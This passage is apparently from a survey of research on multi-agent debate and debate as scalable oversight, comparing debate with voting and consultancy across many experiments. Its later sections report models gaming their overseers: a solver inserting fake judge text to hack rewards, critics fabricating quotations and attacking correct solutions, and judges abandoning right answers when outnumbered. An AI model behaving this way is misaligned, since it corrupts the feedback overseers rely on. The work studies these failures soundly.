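Teams of three discussed the characters one at a time, then voted on each role.

| Puzzles solved by the team, % | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Four characters | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Six characters | 6.0 | 46.7 |
| Eight characters | 3.3 | 36.0 |

The martingale result can't account for changes this large. The agents' individual accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles, so the gain didn't come from the vote alone. One likely reason is that a correct solution to these puzzles is easy to recognize once an agent proposes it.

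Wu and colleagues didn't compare the teams with a baseline that used as much computation. Each agent reconsidered every character in turn, and a single agent that did the same might also have improved. GPT-5 could also break ties in the final vote, which gave some teams outside help. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the agents gained from one another.

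In the experiment, the agents' ability mattered most. Teams with better first answers gave better final answers. A second pass through the characters made no clear difference, and neither did letting agents see one another's confidence. Teams did somewhat better when their first answers produced no clear majority. Hu and colleagues had found much the same on MuSiQue.

### Teams that make different mistakes

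Zhang and colleagues tested mixed teams with a method called Heter-MAD, in which each of an agent's responses can come from any of several models. They report that this improved the existing debate methods they tried it with.

Mixing models can improve a vote as well as a debate, so a mixed team's better debate score doesn't show that the discussion helped. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams scored a point lower after debate than a vote over the same models did. Wynn and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of mixing by comparing a mixed team's votes before and after it talked.

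Their results only partly support mixing models. On MMLU, discussion raised the vote of a team with one agent from each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, so the weaker agents must sometimes have accepted the stronger agent's answer. But GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, so adding two weaker models lowered accuracy far more than discussion raised it. On GSM8K, discussion raised the score of a team with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents from 88.4% to 92.8%, which is still no better than the 93.2% GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

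Mixing different models helps most clearly when they are about equally good and fail on different questions, but even then the gain can be small. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B and found that their successes and failures were much less correlated than those of copies of one model, yet voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

Personas had mixed effects in tests by Choi and colleagues. On professional medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On GSM8K, the best debate with personas scored 89.0%, below the vote's 93.7%.

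### Agents that know different things

Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Each agent can only guess, and a vote among them is a guess too. Once they tell each other what they saw, all three know the answer.

The example illustrates a distinction that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes precise. Messages between agents can contain information about the answer that an agent couldn't get by thinking alone, but only if the agents have different evidence. When they all have the same evidence, discussion may still help them think, but so would using the same computation for more samples or longer reasoning.

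The PACE study tested both situations with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that debated for three rounds. For shared evidence, it used 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Debate scored 56.7% and a vote of sixteen samples scored 58.1%, a difference well within chance. The vote used about 30% fewer tokens.

The debates did make the agents more likely to be wrong together. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. The counting model predicts this effect, but a much weaker one. A unanimous answer after discussion therefore deserves less trust than the same agreement among agents that never talked.

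In a control condition, the program replaced the other agents' messages with text about unrelated questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, so reading relevant arguments added at most a couple of percentage points.

To study split evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used a hidden profile, a design from research on human groups. The agents choose among four candidates. Every agent sees the same four criteria, which favor the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favor the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. The agents can find the right candidate only by combining their private clues.

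| Split evidence, 200 items | % correct |
|---|---|
| Vote of 30 samples from agents with partial evidence | 1.0 |
| Estimated best vote from five such samples | 10.9 |
| Debate | 18.2 |
| Debate with messages about unrelated items | 24.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 |

Debate scored 7.3 points above the estimated accuracy of the planned comparison, a vote of up to five samples. That vote used about a sixth as many tokens, and a stricter estimate of its accuracy cuts debate's lead to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The vote of 30, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added later, used nearly as many tokens as debate and was much less accurate. Most agents' evidence points to the wrong candidate here, so adding votes only makes a wrong majority more likely.

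The debate beat voting but still did worse than random guessing. In only 6.0% of the items, every agent mentioned all its private clues. The agents also reinforced one another's first impressions. When all five had picked the misleading candidate, an agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the messages were about unrelated items.

These results come from one small model, and a more capable one might share its clues more readily. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at length before it answers, got all 50 items right when it had all the evidence but none when the evidence was split among debating agents. Most of what it wrote was reasoning that the other agents couldn't read.

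Discussion can therefore help when the evidence is split among agents, but only if they pass it on. Where one agent can read everything, a single call uses far fewer tokens. Llama reached its 92.5% with one call of about 780 tokens, while the debate used more than 23,000.

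## Whether adversarial debate helps a weaker judge

Debate as oversight has also had its best results when some participants have evidence that others lack. In the tests that established its reputation, two debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't, so the judge depends on them for every fact about it.

### Judges who haven't read the story

These tests use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, some over 10,000 tokens long. One debater defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. When Parrish and colleagues tried this in 2022, with people in all the roles and only one or two turns of argument, the debates didn't make judges significantly more accurate.

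Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer and more flexible debates. Their human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. But debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the skilled human debaters. Michael and colleagues add that mistakes by the dishonest debaters may explain part of the high accuracy, and that the judges had no strong opinion about the story beforehand.

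*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) showed that the method can work with models as debaters. Without the story, model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly and human judges 60%. After reading a debate, they answered 76% and 88% correctly. Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which is important if debate is to be used to supervise ever stronger models.

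However, an information gap favors debate. A judge who hasn't read the story knows little about it, so almost any relevant quotation helps. The debaters can't make quotations up, because a program checks them against the text. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding the right passages, and little from exposing lies. People who supervise a very capable model may instead have all the evidence but be unable to follow it.

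### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of those six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth included images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

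Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Against direct answering, in which the judge hears no argument, the results were mixed.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

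Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves. On the questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and the evidence for that gain is weak. If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 27, and Kenton and colleagues made several such comparisons. There was no clear difference on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

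Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a different problem because it was as capable as the debaters. Such a judge can often work out the answer alone, and half of what it reads in a debate argues for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues had seen something similar when they used one model in every role. We can learn little about oversight from such a test because the judge isn't weaker than the debaters, but it shows that debate can mislead a judge that would have answered correctly without it.

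Longer debates didn't help either, as judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Having each debater write four arguments and submit the most persuasive one, which imitates training with less compute, made no clear difference. When the judges reasoned step by step before deciding, they did no better and often did worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges then paid more attention to their own reasoning than to the debaters' better reasoning.

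These debates are also less structured than the theory assumes. The debaters argue in ordinary prose and don't have to narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can check, as Alice and Bob had to when they counted primes. That may be why extra rounds added nothing. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this less structured kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

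Arguing for the truth was easier for all the debating models than arguing against it. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mostly on the tasks with a hidden article. But *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that an overseer's success rate fell as the model it oversaw became stronger, both in debate and in three other contests. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill.

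### Letting the debater choose its answer

Assigning the answers simplifies an experiment, but a model in training would choose its own. Kenton and colleagues imitated this with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer to defend and its opponent defends the other. In open consultancy, the consultant also chooses its answer but has no opponent. The models chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

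Judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the consultant, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that always agrees with the model is right 84 times but rewards all 16 mistakes, so training on its verdicts would teach the model to repeat its existing answers, including the wrong ones. Now suppose that after a debate the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. It is right only 80 times, but 70 of the 76 answers it rewards are correct, or 92%, compared with 84% for the judge that always agrees.

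### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the opponent choose its side too. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see everything except the solution key.

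They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for the verdict "correct" combines how often that verdict is right with the share of correct solutions that receive it. Macro-F1 averages this score with the one for "incorrect", so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column below gives the share of right verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points of macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
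|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

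Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the two that didn't. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B had a critic no better than itself, and it checked far less with the critic than without one.

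Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. In a June 2026 update to a post about the work, they add a mathematics setting and simplify the condition to the judge being above a certain level of capability.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the pairings where debate helped the judge, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique was therefore enough, and it took less compute than a full debate.

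A commenter on the post *When does debate help a weak judge* objected to the use of macro-F1. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them, but about 0.40 when it approves nine in ten. The judge is right half the time in both cases, so a gain of ten points could come from approving fewer solutions, without any improvement in accuracy.

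Most of this objection does not fit the error rates. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the judges had only become stricter, they would also have rejected more correct solutions.

The same commenter said that the procedure sounds more like a grader with some help than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it isn't adversarial, which is the more serious limitation. The critic gives its own view and can win together with the proposer. Judges who read its critique scored within three points of the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict and skipped the judge. Debate as oversight is for cases where nobody can trust the critic, and this experiment doesn't test them.

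### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people start with a belief, which is closer to how a person would judge a real dispute. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will tend to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research rather than restricted an existing market.

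Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The study collected 507 human judgments across all conditions. It also tested several kinds of panel, in which judges read the debate and then either voted or discussed the question.

| Human judges, % correct | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
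| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
| Debate, panel vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Debate, panel vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The gains from plain debate and from both kinds of vote are statistically significant. Discussion among the judges added almost nothing to what they had learned from the debate. Their confidence was informative, and those who reported at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time.

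The 16-point gain from plain debate looks better than it is, because that group happened to start well below chance. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is only nine points above the consultancy group's, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, a gap that size could be luck. But the gap is in the same direction in every debate condition, so it is hard to dismiss.

Model judges did much better than people before any debate, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate made little consistent difference to their performance.

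| Model judges, % correct | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are significant. Gemma's drop to chance fits what Kenton and colleagues saw with their weakest judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. However, they didn't deliberately vary that gap, and their human judges benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest.

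The researchers also told models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to answer from their assigned viewpoint, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reason to. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

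As in multi-agent debate, models on a panel of judges sometimes gave up correct answers when they were outnumbered. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges gave up their answers more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%).

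This last pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where seven judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain in any kind of panel.

Rahman and colleagues had studied prior beliefs a year earlier, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Their judges, some with mainstream and some with skeptical views, assessed contested claims about COVID-19. Debate did better than consultancy, but people gained less from it than those in the later study, who were less accurate to begin with. Model judges with humanlike personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for the models they gave beliefs to, so the way researchers induce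 a belief seems to matter a good deal.

### Training debaters to win

All of these experiments relied on prompting, which can't show what a model learns after thousands of debates that it wants to win.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used hidden stories again in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, and their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. That training corrected a weakness of the original model, which agreed with consultants 72% of the time whichever side they took. The debater first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then debated copies of itself, writing two speeches at each turn, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

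Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 points, although the training did not reward the debater for making the judge accurate. A consultant trained in the same way became more convincing, but its judge became no more accurate.

Training also changed how the two models quoted the story. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of it as before. The consultant quoted less, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. The debater's skill carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had not trained with, much better than the consultant's did.

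Arnesen and colleagues then took the advantage of debate apart by giving the judge different things to read.

| What the judge reads | % correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for a random side | 68 |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| A consultant for each side, read together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Seven of the nine points come from the judge having arguments for both sides to compare. At most two come from the debaters answering each other, and even those are doubtful, because single-turn debates, which allow no replies, did as well as two-turn debates. In one transcript, the debaters disagree about why a family in a story is traveling, and each tells the judge that the other has misread a quotation. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such replies affected the judge's decisions.

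Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on refutation, but refutation was not the main reason debate helped in this experiment. The experiment also had an information gap and used a small model as the debater. A stronger model might learn to be better at refuting arguments or at confusing the judge.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

A model trained on a judge model's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which raises its reward without improving its work. This is called reward hacking. An opposing debater might prevent it by pointing out the tricks, but the opponent can also learn to exploit the judge.

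Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve competition mathematics problems and criticize solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh and baseless criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with a solution and then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

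The rules encouraged this, because the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for the model, which could already solve most of them. They suggest that Wells and colleagues limited the model to 768 tokens of reasoning for that reason.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far for debate training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgments set the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the comparison condition, the judge read the solution without a critique.

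Kenton and colleagues report that without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. The solver had learned to insert text written as if by the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts went on tracking the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

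| Training reward from | Peak accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6 |
| The judge after a critique | 74.7 |
| The correct answers | 77.3 |

The critique closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, or 45%. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about the 2.1-point gain. Without correct answers to test against, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

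Some of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A model that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The comparison of peaks is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. It also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

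The game also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge, which was biased toward length, ruled against nearly every solution. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. The same tendency toward persuasion led Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) to look for a cooperative alternative in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*.

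Even within the limit, the critic rarely confirmed late in training that a solution was correct. Whether it was prompted to be an honest broker and confirm good solutions or to attack, it produced the same mixture of real objections and quibbles about the wording of the problem, because the reward had overridden the prompt.

This helped when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. They call it a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in training.

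Rebuttals did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words. Verdicts then stayed more reliable, and solutions more accurate, when the solver could answer the critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had brought no advantage. A judge that can't work through a problem has to rely on what the debaters say, which may be why an extra turn mattered here and not in most of the earlier tests.

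The arguments were poor, however. With the weakened judge, critics made up quotations from the solution when the solver could not reply, and solvers who could reply used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The training made solutions better without making the debate more honest. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to use the solutions, but it is more worrying for anyone who hopes that telling the truth will be the winning strategy.

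Another test suggests that the critic fell back on such methods because it had trouble convincing the judge, not because it couldn't tell which solutions were wrong. The researchers used the correct answers to train it separately to recognize wrong solutions and to convince the judge of the right verdict. It learned the first task fairly well but was slow to learn the second.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

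Debate training assumes that an opponent learning to win adds something that an ordinary reviewer doesn't. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives one reason to doubt this. In its mathematical model, the advantage of debate depends on how much the two debaters' knowledge differs. In the experiments of Wells and Kenton and their colleagues, the solver and critic were the same model with different instructions.

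Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested the assumption without training any models. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The group imitated training the solver by selecting the solutions that scored best, and training the critic by selecting the critiques that lowered the scores most.

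On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, a small case of reward hacking. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

With so few problems, the test could easily miss a modest benefit from a trained critic. Sonnet also had to write without reasoning first, so a critic sometimes raised several false alarms before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critic. Training can produce strategies that the model would never have tried, but choosing among 50 samples can't.

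In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a version of the prover-estimator debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result. When the critic was fixed instead of learning along with the solver, training worked no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse.

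## Whether competition or cooperation serves the truth better

Debaters trained to win have invented quotations to sway a judge, and agents looking for agreement have abandoned correct answers. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen and colleagues treat the two procedures as members of a single family that differ in what the participants stand to gain. They think both problems arise because the participants have the wrong incentives.

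A debater gains by persuading the judge, whether or not its answer is right. Agents in a discussion gain by agreeing, so they drop disagreements that could have changed the result. Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, collaborative multi-agent debate (ColMAD), in which a debater should gain only by telling the judge something true and new.

ColMAD keeps two debaters and a judge. Both debaters first answer the question, and if they agree, that answer is final. Otherwise each defends its own answer but is also prompted to add evidence the other has missed, accept the other's valid points, name one way its own argument could fail, and state its confidence. A program checks quotations against the original text, and the judge then decides.

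### Talk that costs nothing

The case against competition rests on an idea from economics called cheap talk, which means messages that the sender can send without effort or penalty and the receiver can't check. Suppose the judge of the treasure-chest problem can't check any step, and Alice says she has gone over her total of 595 twice. She would say so even if her total were wrong, because it might win her the debate. The judge therefore learns nothing from her statement and should ignore it. Once the judge ignores both debaters, neither can gain by saying something more informative, a situation economists call a babbling equilibrium.

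To put this in a formula, let *Y* be 1 if Alice's answer is right and 0 if Bob's is. Let *X*₀ be what the judge knows before the debate, and *M* the messages in it. An ideal judge starts with some odds that Alice is right and multiplies them, for each message *m*, by

P(*m* | *Y* = 1, *X*₀) / P(*m* | *Y* = 0, *X*₀).

If the judge starts out 60% sure of Alice, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A message that is twice as likely when Alice is right raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A message that Alice would send in either case has a ratio of 1 and leaves the judge at 60%. If all the messages are like that, then

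P(*Y* = 1 | *X*₀, *M*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*₀).

Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate, an ideal judge's error rate is the same as it would be with no debate. It can't be higher because the judge can always ignore the debate, and it can't be lower because one of the equilibria is babbling, in which the debaters' arguments carry no information.

They model agreement-seeking as a filter that passes on only what both agents accept, and an ideal judge can't do better with part of a transcript than with all of it. For ColMAD they assume that each debater's reward is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer. This gives the ranking

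*V*<sub>col</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>cos</sub> ≤ *R*(*X*₀) = *V*<sub>cop</sub>,

with collaboration first, consensus second and competition last.

### How much of the ranking survives

The comparison is uneven because it sets the worst equilibrium for competition against the best one for consensus and collaboration. Consensus also has bad equilibria. For example, two agents could always agree on the first answer listed, and a judge would learn nothing from them. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points out that revealing nothing, known as babbling, is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, so it can occur between cooperating agents as well as opponents.

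In the model, ColMAD avoids babbling only because it rewards debaters for information itself, so a debater who babbles earns nothing. If debaters were instead rewarded whenever the judge decided correctly, they would again have no reason to be informative when the judge ignored them. The worst equilibria of competition, consensus and this kind of cooperation would then be equally bad.

Even in its best equilibrium, competition fails if the judge can't check anything. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the right answer. They can make the same statements whichever of them is right, and the judge will react the same way. Alice's chance of beating a skilled Bob therefore depends on the judge's habits, not on the truth. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves something similar for a different game, in which honest and dishonest senders all want the same response from the receiver, so every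 equilibrium is babbling.

If nothing can be checked, debaters can reach a good outcome by cooperating but not by competing. When the sender and the receiver want the same thing, a cheap-talk game can have a fully informative equilibrium as well as the babbling one, and *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) gives examples of games with both.

But Irving and colleagues designed debate for a judge who can check something. In the prime-counting debate, a lying Alice eventually has to claim that 1,048,575 is prime, which the judge tests, while an honest Alice never has to make such a false claim. The arguments that succeed now depend on who is right, so the proof no longer works.

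If the debaters can reduce half of their disputes to a step the judge can check, and the judge is right 60% of the time on the rest, then the judge is right 80% of the time overall. The theorem describes the case where none of the disputes can be reduced this way, and the prime-counting example describes the case where all of them can. For ordinary disputes, the share is presumably somewhere in between, and obfuscated arguments are a reason to fear that it could be small on hard questions.

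A small advantage for the truth may also be enough. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, messages become partly informative again when their costs differ even slightly between senders. Khan and colleagues found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the right answer, which may be such an advantage.

The successes of competitive debate reported by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues more likely came from things the game-theoretic model leaves out, such as quotations that a program had checked. Chen and colleagues say the debaters must have reached an informative equilibrium, but none exists when the debaters know the answer and nobody can check what they say.

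### Finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses

Chen and colleagues tested the three designs on error detection, which means judging whether a model's response contains a mistake. GPT-4 wrote the responses, 140 for each of three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contained a mistake.

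Different models tend to miss different mistakes, so a good protocol could in principle reduce errors by pairing them. If a judge could always pick the right side when two models disagreed, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member.

For competition they used the 2024 protocol of Kenton and colleagues, and for consensus the procedure of Du and colleagues. The first debater's model also served as the judge, so the judge was not clearly weaker than the debaters. The score, F2, combines the share of flagged responses that really are faulty (precision, *P*) with the share of faulty responses that get flagged (recall, *R*), and gives more weight to recall:

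F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

| Average F2 over ten runs (first model is also the judge) | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

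ColMAD beat both competitive and consensus debate with every pair of models, and competition was far behind. When GPT-4o-mini debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in a single run, competition fell to 24.9, while ColMAD scored 82.1. The competitive transcripts contained more invented evidence and overconfident claims. In the consensus transcripts, agents often repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, and a strong agent sometimes gave up a correct verdict to agree with a weaker agent.

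Part of ColMAD's lead comes from skipping the debate when the first answers agree, since the competitive protocol debated every response. Adding the same rule to the competitive protocol raised its score, but not to ColMAD's level.

The theorem can't explain results this bad, because an ideal judge could ignore the debate and so would never do worse after it than before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real judges are easier to mislead than ideal ones. They found that debate can persuade a modest judge model to overlook mistakes it would otherwise catch, which is a different problem from babbling.

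The F2 score also exaggerates the differences. Most of the responses are faulty, so a program that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any average in the table. The next table gives the number of correct verdicts for two of the tasks, calculated from the reported scores and the number of faulty responses. It covers a single run with GPT-4o-mini as judge and Llama as its partner.

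| | Mathematics problems, F2 | Verdicts right, % | Answerable questions, F2 | Verdicts right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every response | 89.1 | 62.1 | 89.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 89.1 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 58.6 |
| Competition | 64.8 | 57.9 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| Consensus | 89.2 | 65.0 | 80.3 | 62.9 |
| ColMAD | 90.1 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 63.6 |

Competition still does worst, but on the mathematics problems it trails ColMAD by 8 points instead of 25. ColMAD leads consensus by one response out of 140 in each task. On the mathematics problems, ColMAD flagged 135 of the 140 responses as faulty, and GPT-4o-mini alone gave more correct verdicts than ColMAD did. The competitive judge flagged only 84. The F2 scores here depend heavily on how readily each method calls a response faulty, and a debater assigned to defend every response makes a judge less ready to do so.

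Chen and colleagues compared ColMAD with voting at equal compute, which many studies that favor a new protocol don't do. At about 14,700 tokens per response, ColMAD scored higher than a vote of 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote drawing on both models leveled off at an F2 of about 82 by 28 calls, while ColMAD scored between 83.1 and 86.3 with the same two models, depending on the judge and the sampling settings. This is some evidence that an exchange between different models can beat a vote, but flagging everything would have scored higher than both.

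Results on other tasks were mixed. On 30 competition mathematics problems, ColMAD solved six with 16 calls, while the better single model solved four. With four or eight calls, ColMAD solved fewer than the single model. ColMAD made no real difference on GSM8K. The clearest gain was in resisting prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. These prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time against ColMAD and 10% to 32% against the single models.

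Cooperation between copies of one model did not improve error detection. When both debaters and the judge were GPT-4o-mini, ColMAD averaged 80.9, compared with 82.2 for the model alone.

### Letting opponents change their minds

Jiang and colleagues drop the fixed positions. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, draws on human mediation, where the parties look for the point their dispute depends on. Two strong models, called consultants, give different answers to a question. In each turn, each consultant lists the points of conflict, assesses which of the two has the better argument on each point, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

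Jiang and colleagues took their questions from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems and kept only the 620 on which exactly one consultant was right at first. The consultants were paired, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma 3 4B.

| Source of the final answer | % correct, average of 12 conditions |
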